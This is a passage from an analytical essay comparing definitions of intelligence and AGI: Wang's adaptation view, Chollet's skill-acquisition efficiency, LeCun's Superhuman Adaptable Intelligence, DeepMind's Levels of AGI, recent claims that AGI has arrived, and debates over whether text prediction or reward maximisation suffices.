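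For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however impressive, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. He also treats adaptation as an attempt, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Legg and Hutter's theoretically perfect agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Wang objects that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility. Legg and Hutter had rejected adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence as either superfluous or wrong, since a machine with unlimited computing power would still be intelligent if one could exist.

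Hammer and Lofthouse (2021) report in *State of AI at the dawn of 2021* that this definition was the most agreed-upon in a survey of 567 participants, although some objected to the resource limits and to the need to adapt in real time. Hammer and Lofthouse work on software based on Wang's own AI system, so they are hardly neutral, but they do report the objections a critic would expect.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept most of Wang's definition but argue that success at tasks should count for more. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that Wang might exclude. A "Resilient Expert", such as a bee, has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Bees navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light and a record of their own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something extraordinary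 but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are Fragile Geniuses, because most would struggle to find food without the knowledge and technology that others supply.

The bee is a weak counterexample. Wang counts only adaptation within an individual's lifetime, and he could reply that the bee's navigation is mostly a product of evolution. The composer is a better one, although someone who composes original symphonies presumably adapts a good deal at the piano. The strongest reason to count success is that Wang treats adaptation as an attempt, so a system could keep adjusting to its experience all its life and never get anything right. It would be odd to call such a system highly intelligent. Wang does allow that one system can be more intelligent than another because it acquires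 knowledge in more forms, reorganises it in more complicated ways or adapts more efficiently, but he gives no formula for combining these.

### Skill divided by what it cost to learn

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives a formula for intelligence based on efficiency. Chollet argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into the system or by supplying practically unlimited training data. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But after OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

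Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. For each task, the score is roughly:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over all the ways training might go and then over the tasks in the range. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of programs. Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains when training begins. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 steps of a 100-step course, only those 10 count as its experience, while all 100 count for a slow learner that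 needs them all. Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest behaviour that works in training is far from what the test will require. A system that could do the task from the start scores poorly, because the task required no generalisation from it.

This formula has no separate term for how a system learns. The feedback in Chollet's set-up can be complete, partial, delayed or absent, so the set-up covers both supervised and reinforcement learning. A system that learns well from rewards gets no extra credit for learning that way, and one that can't learn from rewards scores lower only on tasks that provide no other feedback.

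Chollet also separates the process that produces a skill from the skill itself. In his terms, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is only a "skill program". The kitchen robot with frozen weights would be a skill program too. Even if it makes excellent soup, the intelligence belongs to the process that trained it. Anyone who uses Chollet's measure therefore has to decide whether to apply it to the trained machine or to the training process, and the two can get very different scores.

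He presented the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, treats the definition similarly. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that this is one manifestation of it.

### Two learners and one task

Suppose two systems learn to judge from a photograph whether a loaf of bread is fully baked. Both reach 90% accuracy, the fast learner after 100 labelled photographs and the slow learner after 10,000.

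One environment in Legg and Hutter's measure might show 20,000 photographs and give a reward of 1/20,000 for each correct answer. If each system guesses at random, and is right half the time, until it has seen enough examples, the fast learner's expected score is 0.898 and the slow learner's is 0.70. In an environment with a million photographs, the expected scores would be 0.89996 and 0.896. The fast learner still needs a hundredth as many examples, but its advantage has almost disappeared. A system with the skill built in would have an expected score of 0.9 in both environments, higher than either learner. These are only two environments, though, and the full measure would add in the results from all the others.

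A rough version of Chollet's measure counts each photograph as one unit of experience, whereas his formula counts bits of relevant information. If neither system knew anything relevant at the start, each system's score is its skill divided by the number of photographs it learned from, which is 100 for the fast learner and 10,000 for the slow one. Because both have the same skill, the fast learner scores a hundred times higher.

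Now suppose that the fast learner had already studied 20,000 photographs of cakes and pies. If everything it learned from them was relevant to bread, its denominator rises to 20,100 and the slow learner is about twice as efficient. If only a tenth was relevant, the denominator is 2,100 and the fast learner is still nearly five times as efficient. The ranking changes when the earlier photographs are as useful as 9,900 photographs of bread. In the full formula, that threshold would be somewhat lower, because earlier knowledge also makes the task easier to generalise to, which lowers the numerator.

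| Measure | Nobody knows of any earlier training | The fast learner had seen 20,000 similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Fast learner ahead, by a margin that depends on how long the task lasts | No change |
| Wang | Fast learner adapts more efficiently, but there is no score | No change, since adapting means using past experience |
| Chollet | Fast learner ahead by a factor of 100 | Depends on how much of the earlier training was relevant |

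Chollet's answer may seem unfair to the fast learner because it penalises transfer, here the use of knowledge about cakes to judge bread. He would reply that a comparison on one task has to separate what a system learned during the task from what it already knew. To credit the fast learner for its transfer, one could start measuring before it had seen any cakes and count everything it learned from then on.

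Deciding what the fast learner got from the cakes is a harder problem. If it learned that a golden crust usually means a finished product, that is knowledge about the task, and Chollet would count it against the learner. If it learned how to pick out the informative part of a photograph, it has become better at learning. Chollet says this sort of prior is part of intelligence itself, so it shouldn't count against the learner. He admits in a footnote that the line between the two is subjective, because knowledge also makes it easier to acquire skills.

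### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public argument that followed. LeCun argued that people are highly specialised and fail to notice it. As Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him, "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many that people can't imagine.

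In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a co-author (2026) build on this view to propose that researchers give up AGI as a goal. They want researchers to aim instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills. They also argue that this goal favours self-supervised learning and specialised systems, with separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry, for example.

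They reject three existing definitions of AGI. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible, because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments, and OpenAI's impossible to assess, because a tester would need an ever-growing set of tasks. They think Chollet's is inconsistent, because it concerns general intelligence although Chollet writes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They otherwise consider his definition the closest to their own, but they don't want to measure progress against humans.

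Goldfeder and colleagues' main evidence that humans are specialised is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but computers beat him easily, and a program that can do so is no longer particularly hard to write. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess. But this shows only that computers can reach a higher level at chess than people can. Carlsen learned the game from scratch, and the same brain could have learned law or carpentry. A critic who cares about the ability to learn new things could accept all of Goldfeder and colleagues' claims about chess and still call people general.

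Chollet gives better examples of the limits of human intelligence. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, with difficulty in three and hardly at all in four. These problems are clearly defined and only slightly different from ones that people solve easily, so the failures do suggest a mind adapted to particular kinds of problem. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. A very fit person can do a wide range of things, such as running, swimming and climbing, but the human body evolved on the savanna and would not survive on Venus.

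Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By generality he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any computation, and Hassabis considers both human brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. He added that Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but that it is amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

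Goldfeder and colleagues answered that they weren't confusing the two, because they think humans have neither. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they can't see their blind spots.

Both arguments are weaker than they look. Hassabis's kind of generality is very easy to achieve, so it doesn't distinguish a quick learner from a very slow one. With unlimited time and memory, a program that tried every possible solution would eventually learn a great many things, and Legg and Hutter had already observed that this need not take much intelligence. Hassabis's point about inventing chess and aircraft is more persuasive because it concerns what people achieved with limited time and memory, although they did so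 together and over many generations.

The reply from Goldfeder and colleagues would make any SAI specialised too, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern to find, and no finite machine could handle more than a tiny fraction of them. Showing that people are specialised would require finding many useful, learnable problems that people can't learn to solve. Chollet's examples are a start, but nobody has counted such problems.

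### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two learning or optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, when every problem counts equally.

For example, a kitchen might send out three plates, each hot or cold, while a learner sees the first two and predicts the third. Predicting "same as the last plate" is right in four of the eight possible sequences, predicting the opposite is right in the other four, and any other rule is also right in exactly four. So no rule is better than another without some knowledge of the kitchen. If it tends to send out plates in batches of the same temperature, sequences such as hot, hot, hot become more common, and "same as the last plate" becomes the better rule.

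The theorem therefore depends on giving every problem equal weight. Legg and Hutter had answered this objection in 2007, when another critic raised it. Their measure gives simple environments much more weight than complex ones, so the theorem doesn't apply. They allowed that someone might prove a more general theorem limiting what computable agents can achieve, but they knew of none. Chollet likewise notes that the problems that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over everything conceivable. He concludes from the theorem only that a learner has to make assumptions about its data. On his account, people can learn so much so quickly because of their inborn assumptions.

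Goldfeder and colleagues restate their argument in terms of energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. Unlike the theorem, this argument assumes that each task needs its own share, but someone who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for every book. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and can do harm when they conflict. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the system, so it has to be determined by experiment. In 2021 Hammer and Lofthouse observed that the agents with the best scores across many domains often couldn't compete with agents tuned for one. Their observation was about the systems of the time, and better general systems could change the result.

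The energy argument also applies more strongly to a system that must already be able to do everything than to one that must be able to learn, because a learner can wait until a task turns up before using energy on it. This is a good reason to define AGI by learning rather than performance, but it supports Chollet's definition as much as SAI.

The theorem, as Goldfeder and colleagues use it, would count against their own measure. If every possible problem had equal weight, no system would adapt faster than any other on average, so speed of adaptation could not rank systems. SAI avoids this problem because it covers only tasks that humans can do or that have "utility", which gives some tasks more weight than others. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids the problem in the same way.

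### What has to be fixed before speed means anything

Goldfeder and colleagues present speed as an advantage of definitions based on learning because it is a clear quantity that anyone can measure, but it becomes clear only after several other choices.

A learner's efficiency depends on what is counted. In the bread example, the learner that needed only 100 photographs might take a week to process them, while the one that needed 10,000 might finish in an hour. Chollet lists other things a definition could count, including computing power, time, energy and risk. He chose information because he thought it was the most useful for research at the time. A hospital that trains a system on records it already has may care more about time, and a company whose robot breaks something with each mistake will care about risk.

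Which system learns faster also depends on the level of skill chosen as the target. If the target is 80%, a system that gets to 80% in an hour and never improves is faster than one that gets to 99% in a day, but it never reaches a target of 90%. Chollet therefore compares systems only at a fixed level that all of them can reach. Goldfeder and colleagues set a level for tasks that people already do, by requiring the system to exceed human performance, but they don't set one for tasks that no human can do.

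Someone also has to choose the tasks. One system may learn chemistry faster and another languages, so the ranking depends on how much each subject counts. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined utility, and consider the exact definition largely separate from their argument. But without a definition, two laboratories could measure the same pair of systems and disagree about which is closer to SAI.

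Prior knowledge is probably the hardest of these to settle. As stated, the SAI measure has no term for what a system knew beforehand, so the fast learner would win the bread comparison however many cakes it had seen. A developer could improve the score by training the system on everything likely to come up. LeCun himself seems to want to exclude this. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argues that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skills. Taken literally, that standard is too strict, because a learner with no assumptions can do no better than chance. The practical question is therefore how much prior knowledge to allow.

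Chollet's formula could answer this in principle, but the quantities in it, like Legg and Hutter's K, are impossible to compute exactly. He concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. He instead proposes comparing only systems with similar priors and listing those priors explicitly, as he tried to do in his ARC tests. He adds that such a test is unsuitable for systems that start with more knowledge than the listed priors. This is a serious restriction, because a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone tests it.

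Even when all of this is settled, the result is a scale with no set point at which a system counts as generally intelligent. Chollet accepts this because he regards general intelligence as a matter of degree. SAI is meant to be a goal that a system can reach, but its definition sets no time limit, so a machine that took thirty years to become better than human bakers would meet the definition and still do very badly on SAI's own measure.

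## AGI as performance, however it was learned

People who define AGI by performance hold that AI changes science, work and safety through what it does, and that how it learned to do it is an engineering detail. Similarly, a customer buying bread has no reason to ask how long the baker took to learn the trade.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that a definition of AGI should focus on capabilities, not processes. They wrote that whether a machine can think is an interesting question, but what it can do is much easier to measure and more important for judging its effects. They also noted that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, perform well without learning as humans do, which suggested to them that AGI needn't imitate the brain.

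Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* gives an economic version of the argument. An AI with a narrower range than humans remains a tool that makes workers more productive. One that could do almost everything people do would be more like a large number of extra workers, and because it could also do AI research, it might greatly speed up AI progress. Neither effect depends on whether the AI learned from rewards or from text.

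Safety is less simple, because training may affect what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, as well as what it can do. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate these tendencies separately from capabilities. A regulator could therefore care a great deal about training without making it part of the definition of AGI.

A harder problem for performance definitions is that learning is itself an ability. Such a definition can leave out how a system was trained, but it still has to specify what, if anything, the finished system must be able to learn.

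### Economically valuable work

The best-known performance definition, in OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and doesn't mention learning. Morris and colleagues thought economic value could serve as a measure, but using it requires several decisions.

The charter doesn't specify how to count "most". Suppose a restaurant employs a head chef on £80,000 a year and four dishwashers on £20,000 each. A machine that outperforms the dishwashers can do 80% of the jobs, but only half of the work measured by wages. The charter also doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform. Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold to their own "Exceptional" level, which means performing at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults.

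Morris and colleagues also point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. A system produces economic value only when somebody uses it. A machine might be able to do a paralegal's job but never do it because the law forbids it. Morris and colleagues would consider only whether the machine is able to do the job.

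OpenAI's wording has varied. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses the term "AGI" without defining it.

In practice, a system would probably need some way of learning in order to meet the charter's definition. A receptionist learns which guests complain and which suppliers arrive late, and no developer could supply those facts beforehand. A machine that never learned them would fall behind a human colleague within months unless its developer kept retraining it. The definition allows the system to learn on the job or be retrained, because its only criterion is whether the system does the work better than humans.

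### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions, including OpenAI's, and replaced the single threshold with a grid. One dimension is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, which is either "narrow", for a clearly limited set of tasks, or "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
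|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins |

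A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar models as "Emerging AGI". The models were competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at most other tasks. Their 2025 revision still listed no system as "Competent AGI", the level they thought best matched older ideas of AGI.

The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill. For example, a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. In a later framework, Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The choice of comparison group can greatly change a result. A system that can translate a little Japanese would do better than most of that sample, but might be worse than nearly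 every working translator.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. They treat autonomy as a choice about how to use a system, so under their definition a company could build an AGI and let it act only when asked. OpenAI's charter instead makes high autonomy a condition of AGI.

The grid has drawn criticism for having only two degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines whether definitions like this one could settle a dispute over whether AGI has arrived. It credits the grid with making generality explicit, but finds that the grid needs more detail on how percentiles correspond to levels and has no fixed procedure for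 revisions. Decisions about benchmarks and certification also remain tied to Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in the result.

More basically, nobody can yet apply the grid precisely. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark because they wanted many organisations and disciplines to help choose the tasks. They expected the pass mark to be very high, but probably not 100%, since people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent.

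### Learning as one of the tasks

Morris and colleagues exclude processes from their definition, but they call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. They classify this ability as "metacognitive", along with knowing when to ask for help. Requiring it is consistent with excluding processes, because a tester doesn't need to know how a finished system works to check whether it can learn a new skill.

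Their reason is that developers can't optimise a system in advance for every possible use. Goldfeder and colleagues make much the same point when they argue for defining intelligence by adaptation. Yet they reject the Levels definition as infeasible because, they say, it emphasises direct performance over adaptation. That description fits the definition's headline, but the definition also requires a system to learn.

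It is unclear, however, how firm the requirement is, because Morris and colleagues leave open whether a system must always pass certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones, to count as general. Suppose a benchmark had 100 tasks, five of which tested the learning of a new skill, and the pass mark was 90. A system that failed all five could still score 95 and count as AGI. To make learning a prerequisite, the testers would have to require a pass on those five tasks separately.

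Morris and colleagues place ChatGPT at the Emerging level of their "general" column. The definition of that column includes learning new skills, so they presumably accepted in-context learning as enough for this level. They don't explain this, and someone who thought a skill had to outlast the conversation might have put ChatGPT in the narrow column.

The design of the benchmark also makes learning relevant. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding tasks, because no one can list everything a general system could do. A system with a fixed set of skills could pass this year's version and fail next year's. To keep passing, a system would need either very broad skills or the ability to acquire new ones.

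### Nilsson's educable worker

Nilsson's employment test combines the two views. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), which Adams and colleagues quote in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, he set a performance standard, writing that human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. But rather than building a separate system for each job, he recommended starting with a system that has minimal, although extensive, built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning, and then teaching it.

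Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* lists some of the jobs Nilsson had in mind, including roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, tour guide, and marriage and family counsellor. He would measure progress by the fraction of such jobs that machines could do acceptably. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and replied that humans do all of those things.

No single human does, though. MIRI imagined a vocational exam for every economically important job and doubted that anyone could pass a long list of them, but many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each. "Competent AGI" in Levels also describes a breadth that probably nobody alive has, since it requires being as good as a middling professional at most cognitive tasks.

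People count as generally intelligent, usually because they could have learned jobs they can't do now. A cook who can't draft a contract, for example, might have become a lawyer. Requiring a machine to do most jobs immediately therefore sets a higher standard than the one applied to people. It would be closer to the human standard to require that the machine could be taught most jobs. This is the best argument for Nilsson's educable system, and it doesn't assume that machines must learn as humans do.

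Passing Nilsson's test may not require educability. The test refers to "AI programs" in the plural, so a large collection of specialised programs might do every job on the list. Nilsson later changed the test to measure whether people have the capability to automate jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. A collection of fixed programs would need a new program for each new job, while an educable system could be taught the job.

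In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson asks whether some combination of separate skills would add up to human-level AI. He also lists "educating" programs as one of six approaches, alongside imitating the brain and simulating evolution, and concludes that "we'll have to wait and see" which will succeed.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They based this on the range of topics, tasks, languages and types of data the models could handle, and on what they called "instructability", meaning in-context learning. For example, a user can invent a word game, explain the rules in a prompt and have the model play it.

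Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument depends heavily on learning, although it appears to be purely about performance. They hold that even a system trained on many tasks is narrow if its engineers foresaw all of them. In-context learning matters because it extends a model's range from tasks in its training data to any task that somebody can describe. Without it, by their account, the models would have been closer to a very large collection of narrow skills.

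Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were much less interested in how the models acquired this ability. Some critics say that a system must pass a test and also be built a certain way, for example with built-in machinery for handling symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who favours symbolic methods, dismissed their claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Morris and colleagues objected on different grounds. They agreed that generality was crucial but thought it had to come with adequate performance, so a model that could do mathematics or write code without being reliably correct didn't qualify.

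By 2026 that objection was weaker, and Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, made a new case in *Nature*. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they set out three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation. In Turing tests at San Diego in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. The four judged that leading models had reached the first two levels, and argued that nobody asks the third of ordinary people.

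They compare the machine with an individual. No person knows everything or can solve every problem, so a machine doesn't have to either. This avoids the difficulty with Nilsson's test by requiring less breadth, not by asking what the machine could be taught.

They accept that language models learned about the world differently from humans, and don't count this against the models. They also think that industry leaders who demand "instant learning" ask for more than individual humans can manage. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands instant learning, but Chollet doesn't. His measure compares how much experience different learners need, so a model with PhD-level skills could still compare badly with a student.

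Todd used performance to argue that AGI had not arrived. He said beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. He also thought models were worse than almost all humans at some things, including running a project for more than a couple of days and learning from experience over more than about a week. GPT-5 had scored only 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of human-level abilities.

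If Todd was right about learning, the dispute is about how much that one weakness matters. Chen and colleagues note that an octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, which doesn't make people less intelligent. But unlike controlling eight arms, remembering what happened last month is necessary in almost every ordinary job.

### New problems and new kinds of task

Todd's example of long projects may soon be out of date. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR has found that the time horizons of leading models double within months.

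A model with a time horizon of ten hours fails half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours, a failure rate few employers would accept from an employee. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the comparison are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The tests included few long tasks until January, when METR (2026) raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

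Progress in mathematics was more striking. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated language models' mathematical ability as Emerging, not far above that of an unskilled person. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Chen and colleagues place such results in their second level of evidence.

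The olympiad results bear on the main objection to performance definitions, that vast training data can produce skill that doesn't carry over to new tasks. Chollet used OpenAI Five as an example when he made this argument, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede part of it. When a person passes a law exam, it's reasonable to assume they can handle related legal work. A model's pass is much weaker evidence of that ability, because developers may have tuned the model to the exact types of question in the exam.

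The objection is right that a system's test results don't establish how well it would do outside the test, but this doesn't refute the definition. If a system outperforms people at most valuable work, it meets OpenAI's standard, however much data it needed. A defender of the definition can say that the exam was a bad test and replace it with a better one.

The mathematics olympiad sets new problems every year, so a model can't simply have memorised the solutions, though a critic can still say that the new problems resemble old ones. That objection is weaker for a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, because there is no solution to copy and experts have probably tried the familiar methods. A model that solves such a problem has done something new, however much data it trained on.

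But a new problem isn't necessarily a new kind of task. An experienced chef who invents a dish has done something original, but that is little evidence that the chef could learn to repair boilers. Models train on a great deal of mathematics, and computers can check proofs. Most of METR's tasks involve software, which has similar advantages. Neither kind of evidence covers most of the jobs on Nilsson's list, and the objection still applies to work that is unlike anything in a model's training.

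The reply also doesn't address how much time or computing power a system uses to learn and to solve problems. Suppose a company set 10,000 agents to work on one hard problem and they solved it in 100 hours. That would be more than a century of agent time, which would matter a great deal to anyone who measures intelligence by the resources it uses. Under a pure performance standard, only the fact that they solved the problem would count.

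## Whether one learning mode can produce the others

A performance definition leaves the choice of training methods to engineers, and a learning-mode definition may do the same, even though it seems to offer more guidance on how to build AGI. Suppose a cook had learned only from cookbooks but could also take spoken instructions, copy a colleague's knife work and improve from diners' scores. A list of the cook's learning modes would be accurate, but anyone training the next cook would need only the books. Likewise, if training in one mode gives a machine all the others, a list of modes describes the results of training rather than the methods needed to produce them.

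Researchers have proposed three learning modes that could produce the others: predicting text, maximising reward, and self-supervised learning about how the world works. Each proposal has a modest version, in which the mode can produce some of the others, and a strong version, in which it is the only one a developer needs. The evidence for the modest versions is much better.

### Predicting text

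*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of text, not to learn from examples. The researchers then froze the weights and put new tasks in its input. GPT-3 got 77% of two-digit additions right with only the question, 99.6% after one worked example and 100% after a few dozen. When they gave it an invented verb, "to farduddle", meaning to jump up and down really fast, it used the verb correctly in a sentence.

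Learning to predict text can produce in-context learning because a page sets up patterns that continue further down. If a recipe lists an unusual spice among its ingredients, the spice will probably appear again in the method. A model that uses the top of the page predicts the bottom better, so training strengthens the mechanisms that do this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) describes some of these mechanisms. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. In small models, these heads formed during a short period early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply.

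But other kinds of training can have the same effect. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) used supervised learning to train networks to name handwritten characters. The networks became able to learn new characters from examples in their input, but only when the training data resembled language in certain ways, such as having many rare characters and having the same character appear in clusters. Recurrent networks, an older design, didn't gain this ability from the same data. In-context learning therefore seems to depend on the data and the network's design at least as much as on the learning mode.

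GPT-3's training data also makes it a poor test of the strong version. Although GPT-3 had no teacher, it learned from text that people wrote, which included many instructions, worked examples, corrections and reviews.

### Maximising reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the boldest of the three claims. It hypothesizes that perception, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximize an agent's reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness needs perception to tell dirty plates from clean ones and memory to know where they go. It would do better still if it could understand people discussing a dinner party or persuade children to make less mess. Under this hypothesis, a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would acquire all these abilities because each brings more reward.

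The same reasoning applies to learning modes. Other people are part of the robot's environment, so watching and listening to them are further behaviours that can increase its reward. Silver and colleagues concluded that powerful reinforcement learning agents could be a solution to AGI. They doubted that prediction could be a solution, because a prediction doesn't determine which action an agent should choose.

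The best evidence for the skill part of this claim comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and the rules of chess, and became stronger than the best existing program by playing itself 44 million times. But it never had to follow an instruction or copy anyone. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman, Chen and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence that reward can produce a new way of learning. It used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many slot-machine problems and mazes. The network could then learn to solve new problems from the rewards it received, even with its weights frozen. Training had produced a second, faster learner inside the network, although this learner also relied on reward.

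In *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that its supporters argue that it is consistent with known solutions instead of giving specific evidence for it. Glukhov, in *Reward is not enough* (2022), denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, language, imitation and the other abilities on the list. He traces the idea to the economists' model of people as self-interested maximisers and to radical behaviourism, which explained behaviour by its history of rewards. These origins don't make the idea wrong, but the comparison with behaviourism identifies a weakness. It is nearly always possible to name, after the fact, some reward that a behaviour served, so such explanations are very hard to refute.

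A more technical objection concerns which goals a reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and what the agent does in it, can't express some tasks. This objection challenges Sutton's older idea that all goals amount to maximising a total of rewards, not the claim that reward is enough for intelligence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates the two claims.

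For example, suppose a robot folds napkins into triangles or squares in two dining rooms and keeps no record of what it did in the first. Its owner accepts either shape as long as the rooms match, and rewards each room separately. A triangle earns *a* in the first room and *c* in the second, and a square earns *b* in the first and *d* in the second. Matching must always earn more than not matching, so *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* must each be larger than both *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. No choice of numbers works, because the two matching totals add up to the same sum as the two mismatched totals. The owner can fix this by giving a single reward based on both rooms. The proof therefore rules out a simple kind of reward, but not the broader hypothesis.

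*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to combining all of an agent's aims into a single number. Silver and colleagues think one number can represent a weighted mixture of aims, such as a robot working quickly and not breaking plates. But someone has to choose the weights, and an owner who later cares more about plates may have to train the robot again. An agent that kept the two scores separate could adjust more easily.

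None of these objections settles whether reward training would produce the other learning modes in practice. The bigger obstacle is how much experience it would take, about which Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee. A learner that starts with only reward has to discover by trial and error that listening is useful. If it is cooking pufferfish, its mistakes can kill customers, so it may not get enough trials to learn this.

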